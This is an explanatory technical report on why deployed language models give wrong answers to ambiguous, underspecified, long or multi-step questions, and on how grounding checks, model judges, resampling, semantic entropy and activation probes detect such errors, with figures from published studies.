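# Catching and preventing wrong answers to complex or ambiguous questions in deployed language models

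## How complex and ambiguous questions lead to wrong answers

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies use these models to build chat assistants, search tools and customer-service systems that answer questions asked in ordinary language. Some of the answers are wrong, and the wrong ones tend to sound as confident as the right ones. A fluent statement that is false, or that the sources given to the model do not support, is usually called a hallucination.

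One kind of remedy is an output guardrail, which checks the finished answer before the user sees it and can pass, block or change it, or escalate it to a person. The other kind acts earlier, on how the model decides whether to answer, ask a clarifying question, state an assumption or decline. Which kind can help depends largely on what made the question hard.

### Ambiguous, underspecified and complex questions

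An ambiguous question has two or more reasonable readings with different correct answers. For example, "When did the first Harry Potter film come out?" could refer to the film's London premiere on 4 November 2001 or its release in British and American cinemas on 16 November.

An underspecified question lacks a detail that the answer depends on, such as a year, a place or a patient's condition. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who was the president?", which nobody can answer without knowing the year.

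A complex input is hard because it is long, has many steps or conditions, or has facts scattered across it, even if its meaning is clear. In one school problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that answers "three hours" has interpreted the question correctly but left out the melting.

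Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between ambiguous and underspecified questions. *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, a survey by Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025), counts missing context as one type of ambiguity, alongside unclear grammar and unclear word meaning. It also identifies two earlier studies that put the same example question into different categories. One can always treat an underspecified question as an ambiguous one with a reading for every possible value of the missing detail. The practical difference is the number of readings, since one answer can easily include two release dates but not a few dozen presidents.

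### How common ambiguity is

Much of the evidence on this is based on one dataset. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. When workers found several answers, they also rewrote the question once for each answer, with the smallest edit that would single it out. In the development portion of about 2,000 questions, 49% had one answer, 23% had two, 14% had three and 13% had four or more. The share with several answers was higher in the test portion, at 56%, but the source collection over-samples difficult questions there.

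Few of these ambiguities are obvious from the wording. In a sample of 100, the most common type (39%) was an unclear reference to an event. For example, a question about the marriage of two *Grey's Anatomy* characters could refer to their informal marriage in season 5 or their legal one in season 7. Another 23% involved names that fit more than one person or thing, such as Clay Matthews, the name of two American football players. The workers often noticed the second reading only after reading several pages.

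The "over half" figure is the share of search questions that have more than one defensible answer, which is probably much larger than the share on which a user would be misled. The workers looked for every answer they could defend, without considering how likely each reading was, and most people who ask when a film came out surely mean in cinemas. The workers also found the job hard, and when two of them annotated the same question, their sets of answers scored only 60.8 out of 100 for overlap.

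### One right answer or several

A model may miss the one right answer to a complex question. An ambiguous question has several right answers, and the model usually picks one without mentioning the others. Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from the model's lack of knowledge or ability, and better documents or more computation can reduce it. They call it aleatoric when it comes from the question itself, because several answers are legitimate. For example, if a user asks about a wedding in *Grey's Anatomy* without saying which one, knowing more about the show won't tell the model which wedding the user meant.

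Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous, first alone and then with relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on the clear questions but only from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap between clear and ambiguous questions grew from 5.4 to 16.4 points. The passages supplied missing knowledge, but they did not show what the user meant by an ambiguous question. All ten models were of the GPT-4.1 generation or older, so the exact numbers are dated, but the reason for the gap does not depend on the model.

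### The path of a request

Suppose a viewer in Britain asks a television-listings assistant, "When does *MasterChef Junior* start in 2018?" The American and British start dates differ. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents for the question and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

| Stage | What happens to the question | Remedies that act here |
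|---|---|---|
| Input | The system receives the question and any earlier messages. Neither names a country. | Detecting the ambiguity; asking a clarifying question; rewriting the question, splitting it up or routing it to another model |
| Retrieval | A search returns mostly American listings. | Searching separately for each reading |
| Generation | The model writes an answer and gives the American date. | Training the model to ask or abstain; giving an answer for each reading |
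| Output check | A guardrail examines the draft answer. | Grounding checks; repeated sampling; probes; formal rules; model judges |
| Delivery | The viewer receives the answer, a warning, a refusal or a human agent. | Setting the threshold for a flag; choosing what to do with flagged answers |

A clarifying question is one the model asks the user to find out what they meant. Abstention means declining to answer directly, either by admitting ignorance or by saying that more information is needed. A grounding check tests whether the supplied documents support each claim in the answer. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question several times, and semantic entropy measures how widely the answers differ in meaning. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while producing its answer. A model judge is a second language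 model instructed to assess the first one's work.

In the *MasterChef* case, the grounding check would find nothing wrong, because an American listing does support the American date. The mistake happened two stages earlier. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes a general pattern in which the model settles on one reading and bases every later step on it, and engineers then tend to blame faulty reasoning.

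Remedies also differ in how risky they are when they go wrong. Tanjim and colleagues rate silently rewriting the question as high-risk, since the user never learns about it. They rate an answer that covers several readings as low-risk and a clarifying question as risk-free, though it requires an extra turn from the user.

### Three measures for judging a check

Most detectors give each answer a risk score, and an operator chooses the score above which to act. For example, if a system gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong, a detector might flag 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones.

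The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that the check wrongly flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Even at this rate, more than half of the 170 flagged answers are correct. Coverage is the share of questions that the system still answers. If the system blocks every flagged answer, coverage falls to 83%, and the error rate among the answers it gives drops from 10% to about 2.4%.

AUROC measures a detector's performance without depending on a particular threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different false alarm rates at the threshold an operator needs.

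### Answering correctly every time

The strongest models of late 2026 solve research problems in mathematics, but they may still make errors on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these runs, the paper estimated how often a single try succeeds, and how often 16 tries, four on each member of a family, all succeed.

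| Model | Single try correct | All 16 tries correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Nearly every model could solve at least one question in nearly every family, so they mostly lacked consistency. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, an accuracy of 97.8% would leave only about 70% of families without a mistake in 16 tries. It does better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and half from questions it got wrong on only some runs. Asking again can expose the inconsistent errors, but it will often miss the consistent ones because the model may repeat the same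 wrong answer.

These rates do not apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On the text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 tries right 83% to 97% of the time. People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

The researchers also discarded any family whose original question was ambiguous, so almost all the failures come from gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning rather than from ambiguity in the question. More reasoning before the answer raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematical and symbolic families (all 16 tries), but by only three points on images. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or had accepted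 a false premise. In only 4% did it give no definite answer.

### Longer inputs

Older models lost accuracy quickly as inputs grew. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) recounts the results of NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no wording with the sentence that answers it. At 32,000 tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word), 11 of 13 models were less than half as accurate as on short inputs, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

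Newer models stay accurate on longer inputs, but they differ widely. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Overall scores for the whole range were on average 24.3% lower than scores for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Scores fell most for finding passages and answering questions from them. GPT-5.2's question-answering score, for example, fell from 74.9 to 30.5. Part of the loss came simply from missing text, because the test cut the middle out of any input that exceeded a model's limit.

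It is less clear that length itself lowers accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports more than 126,000 trials on five models, including the very small Qwen2.5-1.5B. When neutral filler surrounded the relevant passage, four of the five stayed at least 97% accurate up to 4,000 tokens, and the Qwen model did so up to 32,000. A few sentences that contradicted the passage eliminated most of the accuracy. These results may not extend to the largest models, but *Instruction Capacity* cites a similar finding for Llama 4 Maverick. At a fixed input length, that model was almost always right when it had to track two items with changing values, but right less than 5% of the time with 46.

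In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 both lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens and made the least use of evidence near the middle of the input. All this suggests that, for a company that feeds documents to a model, a set of near-duplicates and outdated versions is worse than a file that is merely long.

### More steps

Longer inputs reduce accuracy most when the model has to combine what it finds. *LEAPS* (2026) compared several abilities at lengths between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Simple recall stayed roughly level, but the ability to follow a chain of changes declined steadily, because missing one change makes everything after it wrong.

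The number of steps a question requires also affects accuracy. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, from small open ones to GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require two, three or four linked facts, using documents retrieved by seven different search methods. The average score for overlap with the correct answer was 40.0 out of 100 for two facts, 31.6 for three and 20.0 for four. The three groups contain different questions, so some of the decline may reflect harder subject matter. Still, the score fell by half between two facts and four, which is about what one would expect if each extra fact adds another chance to retrieve the wrong document or miss a connection between facts.

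### Details spread over several messages

People rarely state everything at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse language models do as a result. They cut complete tasks into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one of their examples, the snowball problem above, the user first asks how long before Jay is ready, then mentions the snowball fight with his sister, his rate of 20 snowballs an hour and his target of 60, and only at the end says that some of them melt.

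Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance fell by an average of 39% when a task was split across several messages instead of given in one. Models that received all the pieces as one list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording did not cause the drop. The models lost little ability but became much less consistent. Scores in their best runs dropped by 16%, while the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. They tended to offer a full solution too early, guess the missing details and keep those guesses after the real details arrived. In the conference version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out that the scoring favoured conversations, because each one earned the score of its best attempt, while a single message allowed only one attempt.

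Later models do somewhat better. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks, scored from 0 to 1, and found that GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137, Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 and the older GPT-4o lost 0.193. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent OpenAI model in these conversation tests, predates the GPT-6 models that lead *Humanity's First Exam*.

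Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies cause the failures. They took finished conversations, replaced each earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model regenerate its final answer. On tasks with a clear right or wrong result, 51% of the failures became successes, but 15% of the successes became failures. Early guesses evidently mislead a model in many conversations, but in others the earlier replies contain work that the final answer depends on, so removing every reply is a crude fix.

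The simulated users in these studies are tidier than real ones. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score on it fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. The second question is different and may be harder, so the conversation itself may not account for the whole drop.

When a user spreads a question over several messages, a system that retrieves documents can go wrong in its search or in its answer. Handa and Azad found an average loss of 11.7% when the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, and 16.3% when it searched with only the latest message. In some set-ups, the rephrased question retrieved the wrong documents. In others, the system retrieved the right documents over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to combine them.

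## Checking an answer against source documents

A system that retrieves documents can fetch the wrong ones, or fetch the right ones and misreport them. A grounding check looks for misreporting. An operator can add one to almost any retrieval system, because the check needs only the question, the documents and the answer.

The check measures whether the source documents support a statement, so it flags true statements that the documents don't mention and passes false ones that they contain.

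### The check step by step

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, illustrate the procedure with a question about the rules for a free trial. The system has retrieved four sentences of company policy:

- Sentence 1: only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
- Sentence 2: only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity first.
- Sentence 3: the trial lasts 14 days.
- Sentence 4: users who qualify may ask for one extension of seven days.

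Suppose the model answers that the trial lasts 14 days, that verified new users can extend it once by seven days, and that it includes priority email support. (The answer in the paper makes two more claims, both of which contradict the policy.) The check then runs as follows.

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. It works without the documents at this stage, so they can't influence its wording, and it keeps every negation, number and date.
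2. The check pairs each claim with passages from the documents. Here the passages are overlapping windows of two sentences.
3. A scorer decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
4. The check combines these results into one score for the answer.
5. It compares the score with a threshold and flags the answer if the score is too low.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | All four together |
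|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasts 14 days | No support | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can extend it once by seven days | No support | No support | No support | Supported |
| It includes priority email support | No support | No support | No support | No support |

The claim about the extension draws on sentences 1, 2 and 4, but no window contains all three. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second pass in which the scorer reads all the documents at once.

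There are several ways to combine the results. RAGAS, an open-source evaluation toolkit, scores an answer by the share of its claims that are supported, with each claim weighted equally, according to *GSAR* (2026). The trial answer would score two out of three, or 0.67, so it would be flagged at a threshold of 0.8 but pass at 0.6. However, an answer with one invented claim among twenty would still score 0.95. Yu and colleagues instead flag the whole answer if any claim fails.

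Some evidence favours the stricter rule of judging an answer by its worst sentence. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared this rule with averaging the sentence scores, using the same answers. Using the worst sentence raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.814 on one dataset and from 0.608 to 0.697 on a second. On a third, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

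### The RAGTruth dataset

Much of the evidence on grounding checks comes from the *RAGTruth* dataset (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 answers to 2,965 inputs from six 2023 models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2. The models had to answer everyday questions from three web passages, describe a restaurant or bar from a structured record, or summarise a news article. Researchers train detectors on 15,090 of the answers and test them on the other 2,700.

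Two annotators read each answer and marked every span of text that contradicted the source or went beyond it. One passage said that the best ultrasound pictures come between weeks 24 and 30 of pregnancy, but the model gave weeks 20 to 32. The annotators also marked details that the source did not mention but that may well be true, such as that a restaurant accepts credit cards. They found at least one marked span in 43% of all answers. The rate was 29% for answers to questions and 69% for descriptions written from records.

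The labels are less reliable than they first appeared. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers, but they seem to have missed many of the same errors. When Yu and colleagues relabelled the test answers, they found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination. An earlier relabelling of 408 answers had increased the marked spans from 86 to 865. Some detections counted as false alarms under the original labels must therefore be correct. People generally find hallucinations hard to label. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators were about 77% accurate individually and 89% accurate when two agreed.

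### Similarity of meaning

The scorers that need the least compute measure how similar an answer is to its source, without checking whether the two agree. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the two lists match, with 1 for a perfect match.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (Russo, Bombini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this method to help engineers consult European railway specifications. Before the model answers, the system compares the retrieved passages with the question, and their average similarity to it must be at least 0.3. The system then compares the answer with the same passages, and the average must be at least 0.5. If either check fails, the engineer sees a standard message instead of an answer.

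In the first round of testing, this message appeared even when it wasn't needed. Averaging the passages' scores may have contributed to the problem, because two irrelevant passages can pull down the average even when a third is highly relevant. The second round went better, after the team added keyword search to the retrieval step and rewrote the model's instructions. Russo and colleagues do not report how many wrong answers the guardrail caught.

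Embedding similarity between an answer and its source documents is a reasonable way to catch off-topic answers but a poor test of accuracy, since "verification is required" and "verification is not required" are about the same subject and get similar embeddings.

### Matching values and checking arithmetic

Another method, which takes little compute, searches the source for each number, name or date in the answer. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version from FlowX.AI, which sells document-processing software. Suppose a model reads an invoice and correctly reports a total of €1,234.56. The check gives 0.30 for finding that figure in the document, 0.40 for finding it next to a label such as "Total Due", and 0.15 each for a valid format and a plausible size, so this figure scores 1.00. If the model had swapped two digits and reported €1,243.56,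 the figure would pass only the format and size tests and score 0.30. The check also adds up the line items, and their sum would not match the wrong total.

The company tested a simplified version on RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers. The AUROC was 0.640 overall, 0.667 for descriptions written from records, 0.575 for summaries and 0.569 for answers to questions. At the threshold chosen on the training data, the check caught 84% of the hallucinated answers, but 58% of its flags were wrong. These figures imply a false alarm rate of about 64%, which is far too high for a general assistant.

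Matching fails partly because an invented answer often reuses real values. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) examined the values that models fill in when they call a tool, such as a date or an account name. About half of the hallucinated values appeared somewhere in the conversation, attached to something else, while about a quarter of the correct values did not appear word for word. Simple matching had an AUROC of 0.670. Matching works much better on forms and invoices, where every value has a fixed place, than on prose.

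### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier is a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Sardana (2025), in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, gives an example using Vectara's classifier, HHEM. If the source says that someone is in the United States and the answer says that they are in California, HHEM scores the answer 0.3, because the source is consistent with the answer but does not imply it.

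Bouke compared several such classifiers on the same RAGTruth sentences. A standard classifier that read the documents passage by passage had an AUROC of 0.721. MiniCheck, a fact-checking classifier, reached 0.792 when it read passage by passage and 0.831 when it read all the documents at once. It needed about 717 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly one twenty-eighth as many as a model judge.

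Bouke's own method needs no specially trained classifier. A small language model calculates how probable each sentence of the answer is, first with the documents and then without them. A sentence that depends on the documents should become much less probable without them, so the method flags any sentence whose probability hardly changes. The AUROC was 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, depending on the model, but only 0.603 on a set of mainly short medical questions. A model can often answer those from memory, so removing the documents changes the probabilities little even when the documents support the answer.

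### Token-level detectors and HaluGate

Some detectors label every token of the answer as supported or unsupported, so that a product can highlight the doubtful words. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a small model on RAGTruth to do this. It handles 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. Its F1 score for spotting hallucinated answers was 79.2%. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of bad answers caught).

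The older GPT-4-turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 63.4% on the same test. It caught 97.9% of the hallucinated answers, but more than half of its flags were wrong. LettuceDetect, however, had the advantage of training on the same kind of data. Its F1 also varied by task: 88.5% on descriptions written from records, 70.2% on answers to questions and 59.7% on summaries.

HaluGate, part of the open-source vLLM project for running language models, uses a similar detector in software for live products. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* explains how it works. A classifier first separates requests that need checking, such as "When was Einstein born?", from those that don't, such as a request for a poem about autumn. The project estimates that about 35% of requests in live use need no check, and the classifier lets these through in 12 milliseconds.

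If a request needs checking, the token-level detector compares the answer with the documents or tool results. In one example, a tool result gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887 to 1889 and its height as 330 metres, but the model answers "1950" and "500 meters". The detector flags both, and an entailment classifier then examines each flagged span. The classifier removes the flag if the source supports the span, and otherwise records whether the source contradicts the span or doesn't mention it.

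The full check adds 76 milliseconds in the typical case and 162 in the slowest 1%, though the delay grows with the length of the documents. On its own, the token-level detector has an F1 of 59%. It misses nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of its flags are false alarms. The entailment classifier can remove some of the false alarms, but it can't catch hallucinations the detector missed, because it checks only the flagged spans. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the two together. When a factual request comes with no documents or tool results, HaluGate labels the answer as unverified.

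### Model judges

A model judge works from instructions and needs no training. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) shows how to build one for a customer-service assistant. The judge receives the company's help articles, the conversation and the latest reply. It scores each sentence of the reply 1 or 0 for factual accuracy, for relevance and for compliance with company policy. OpenAI advises starting with the most capable model and switching to a cheaper one only after thorough testing.

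Judges were the most accurate scorers in both of the 2026 comparisons on RAGTruth. In Bouke's, a judge with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an AUROC of 0.853 on single sentences. Răduță and colleagues tested two newer small models as judges of whole answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUROC of 0.846 and GPT-5.4-mini had 0.843. Averaging either judge's score with the team's value-matching score made the result slightly worse, because value matching was less accurate.

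The drawbacks are delay and cost. The vLLM project estimates that a GPT-4 judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request, although prices have fallen a great deal since GPT-4 was current.

### How the scorers compare

| Way of scoring | Example | Result on RAGTruth | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Russo and colleagues | Not tested | No extra call to a language model |
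| Matching values, with arithmetic | Răduță and colleagues | AUROC 0.640, whole answers | No extra call to a language model |
| Probability with and without the documents | Bouke | AUROC 0.717–0.745, sentences | 429 billion operations per sentence with the smallest model |
| Entailment classifier | MiniCheck, reading all passages | AUROC 0.831, sentences | 717 billion operations per sentence |
| Token-level detector | LettuceDetect | F1 79.2%, whole answers | 30–60 answers a second |
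| Model judge | 14-billion-parameter model | AUROC 0.853, sentences | 20,376 billion operations per sentence |
| Model judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | AUROC 0.846, whole answers | Not reported |

Readers can compare Bouke's three rows directly. They can also compare value matching with Claude Haiku 4.5, since Răduță and colleagues tested both on the same answers. Comparisons between studies are less reliable. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, warn that detector scores depend heavily on how a benchmark defines an error, how it obtained its examples and whether it counts tokens, sentences or whole answers. The same detector can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another.

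Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested commercial and open detectors on four sets of summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed. Guessing would score 50%. The best detector, GPT-4o as a judge, averaged 77.4%, while the largest version of MiniCheck averaged 73.5% and HHEM 67.1%. GPT-4o scored 85.1% on RAGTruth's summaries but at most 65.9% on FaithBench, a set of articles chosen because earlier detectors had disagreed about them. Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, so its modest score adds to the study's credibility.

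Showing a judge other summaries of the same article, with the errors already marked by people, raised its balanced accuracy on FaithBench considerably, to 84.0%. This method is useful for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, but a live system rarely has such labels for the document it is checking.

The studies differ on whether splitting an answer into claims helps. Yu and colleagues attribute most of their method's advantage to splitting. Their method had an F1 of 0.776 on the 408 relabelled answers, against 0.424 for the best competing detector. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, splitting improved most of the small classifiers, by up to seven points. But the largest MiniCheck did slightly better on whole summaries, as did GPT-4o, although its instructions also differed. A likely explanation is that weak scorers benefit from simpler claims, while strong ones can handle the full text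 and lose useful context when it is split.

Judges are better than specially trained classifiers at catching wrong answers to complex questions. Sardana tested detectors on six sets of questions with documents, and counted an answer as bad if it was incorrect, whatever the documents said. On questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, only an ordinary judge running on GPT-4o-mini and a product from Cleanlab were much use. The Cleanlab product, which combines a judge with repeated sampling, did best. Sardana's code is in Cleanlab's repository, so the comparison may not be independent. The result is still plausible, because a classifier that looks for matching statements cannot redo a calculation.

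### Where the check goes wrong

The most serious gap is that the check can miss wrong answers to ambiguous questions, as in the *MasterChef* case. Suppose the company in the first example also has a business plan with a 30-day trial, and a business customer asks how long the free trial lasts. If the system retrieves only the consumer policy, the answer "14 days" gets a perfect score. A stricter threshold would not catch the error, because the check tests only the claims in the answer, not whether the answer omits another reading of the question.

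If the search returned both policies, the check might detect the conflict. In the first pass of Yu and colleagues' method, one contradicting passage outweighs any number of supporting ones, so the 30-day policy would count against the answer, though the second pass could still accept it. Bouke suggests showing the user the supporting passage. A business customer who saw the words "consumer plan" might then notice the mistake.

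With complex questions, the check may make the opposite error and flag a correct answer because its support is scattered. If the model had left out the email support and made only the two true claims about the trial, a check that read one window at a time would have found support for just one of them. The answer would have scored 0.5, which most thresholds would flag. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that searches over several rounds, reports that its own judge gave no credit to claims that rested on two or more passages together. Such claims are common in answers that draw on many sources. Bouke's method can also flag a sentence when several passages repeat the same fact, since removing any one of them makes little difference.

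Giving the scorer all the documents at once reduces these false alarms and probably explains much of MiniCheck's improvement from 0.792 to 0.831. But Yu and colleagues warn that a judge reading a long set of documents in one go may miss subtle contradictions, so they check window by window first. Their second pass helped on only some of the data.

This check doesn't catch errors in the source. If the policy page still lists 14 days when the company now offers seven, the check passes an answer of "14 days" and flags the correct answer, "seven days". A company that treats its documents as the official record may want this behaviour, but the accuracy of the answers then depends on how well it maintains the documents.

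## Checking an answer by resampling it or reading the model's internal state

A grounding check needs documents, and many questions come without any. If someone asks a chat assistant when a bridge opened, the system may have only the model itself to check the answer against. Other checks therefore look for signs that the model was unsure. These checks measure uncertainty rather than truth, so they tend to miss mistakes the model makes confidently.

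These checks differ in how much access to the model they need. Some use only the text of its answers, so they work with any commercial model. Others need the probability the model gave each token, which some providers don't disclose. Probes need the model's activations, so the operator usually has to run the model on its own machines. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) ranks these signals by how much information they carry. Activations determine the token probabilities, and the token probabilities determine which meanings turn up in the answers, so each step can lose information but not add any.

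### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest text-only check is to ask the model for its confidence. In *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, the model receives the question and its own answer again and outputs a number from 0 to 1. The risk score is one minus that number.

In a variant called self-evaluation, the model grades its own answer as correct or incorrect. If the operator can see token probabilities, the check uses the probability of "correct" instead of the word alone. For example, if two answers are both graded "correct", one with a probability of 0.99 and the other with 0.55, the second is riskier.

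### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, assumes that repeated answers will be consistent if a model has learned a fact and will vary if it is fabricating one. OpenHalDet runs this method.

1. The model answers the question once, and then five more times with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. The check splits the first answer into sentences.
3. An entailment classifier estimates how likely each extra answer is to contradict each sentence.
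4. The check averages these estimates over the five extra answers, and the worst sentence sets the score.

Suppose the first answer says that a singer was born in Leeds and studied law. If the extra answers name four different towns but all mention law, the sentence about the birthplace gets a high score and the sentence about law gets a low one. Another version of SelfCheckGPT measures how similar the sentences are instead of looking for contradictions.

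### Perplexity and semantic entropy

Computing perplexity requires only one answer, along with the probability the model gave each token. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11, and if every token had 0.5, it is 2.

The weakness of perplexity is that a model can be unsure how to phrase something without being unsure of the fact. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are the same answer, but they compete for probability. Semantic entropy deals with this by counting meanings instead of words. The system samples several answers and puts two of them in the same cluster if each one entails the other. It then calculates

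H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the share of probability that falls in cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. Suppose the model gives the year a bridge opened ten times. Six answers say 1932, three say 1933 and one says 1930. If all ten answers carry equal weight, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would score 0, and ten different ones would score 2.30. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the full method weights each answer by the probability the model assigned to it, rather than equally, and scales the weights so that they add up to one.

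The score measures the model's uncertainty about the question, not about any one answer. In this example, 1932 and 1930 both get a score of 0.90, although the model is clearly more likely to answer 1932.

### The same wrong answer every time

If all the samples give the same wrong answer, semantic entropy is zero and the answer looks safe. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets, the answer was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all the samples agreed. They propose using the raw scores the model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities, because the conversion discards how strong the scores were. On questions where all the samples agreed, their method reached an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is still weak but better than the 0.5 that semantic entropy cannot exceed.

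Checks that rely on consistency can fail badly on popular misconceptions. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested one that samples ten answers and measures how much the model's activations vary between them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about facts that people often get wrong, the model repeated myths more consistently than the truth, and the check's AUROC was 0.27, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

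The opposite error happens too, because an ambiguous question can spread a well-informed model's answers over several correct meanings.

### Probes

A probe learns from examples what the model's activations look like when the model is wrong. SAPLMA, also from 2023, is the best-known method of this kind. The operator builds a probe in four steps.

1. The model answers a set of questions, and someone labels each answer right or wrong.
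2. The operator records the activations at one layer of the model, often averaged over the tokens of the answer. Each answer becomes a list of a few thousand numbers.
3. A small classifier learns to predict the label from the list.
4. In use, the classifier reads the activations behind each new answer and gives the probability that it is wrong.

The simplest classifier is logistic regression, which calculates P(wrong) = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w holds a learned weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Other probes learn to predict semantic entropy, so the operator needs to sample multiple answers to the same question only when training them.

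A probe doesn't need many labels, but the labels have to match the questions that the system will face. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA came close to its best result on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers. They also built their own probe, DRIFT, which reads how the activations change between layers. When they trained it on HaluBench, a mixed question set, it had an AUROC of 0.80 there but only 0.48 to 0.60 on five other datasets.

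A probe can also give a warning before the model has written anything. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on seven small models answering 500 trivia questions. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the activations just before the first word of the answer had an AUROC of 0.63. But the effect was small, and after correction for multiple tests, only one of the seven models showed a significantly stronger signal before the answer than a few words into it.

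Roy and colleagues also tried to repair the wrong answers by pushing the activations in the direction the probe associated with correct answers. This didn't fix a single answer in any of the seven models. They tested only one kind of push, at one layer and one position, so a more elaborate intervention might do better.

### Results by type of task

OpenHalDet covers 17 datasets and four main models: Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Each model wrote its own answers, and GPT-4o-mini labelled them correct or hallucinated by comparing them with reference answers. The comparison excluded refusals.

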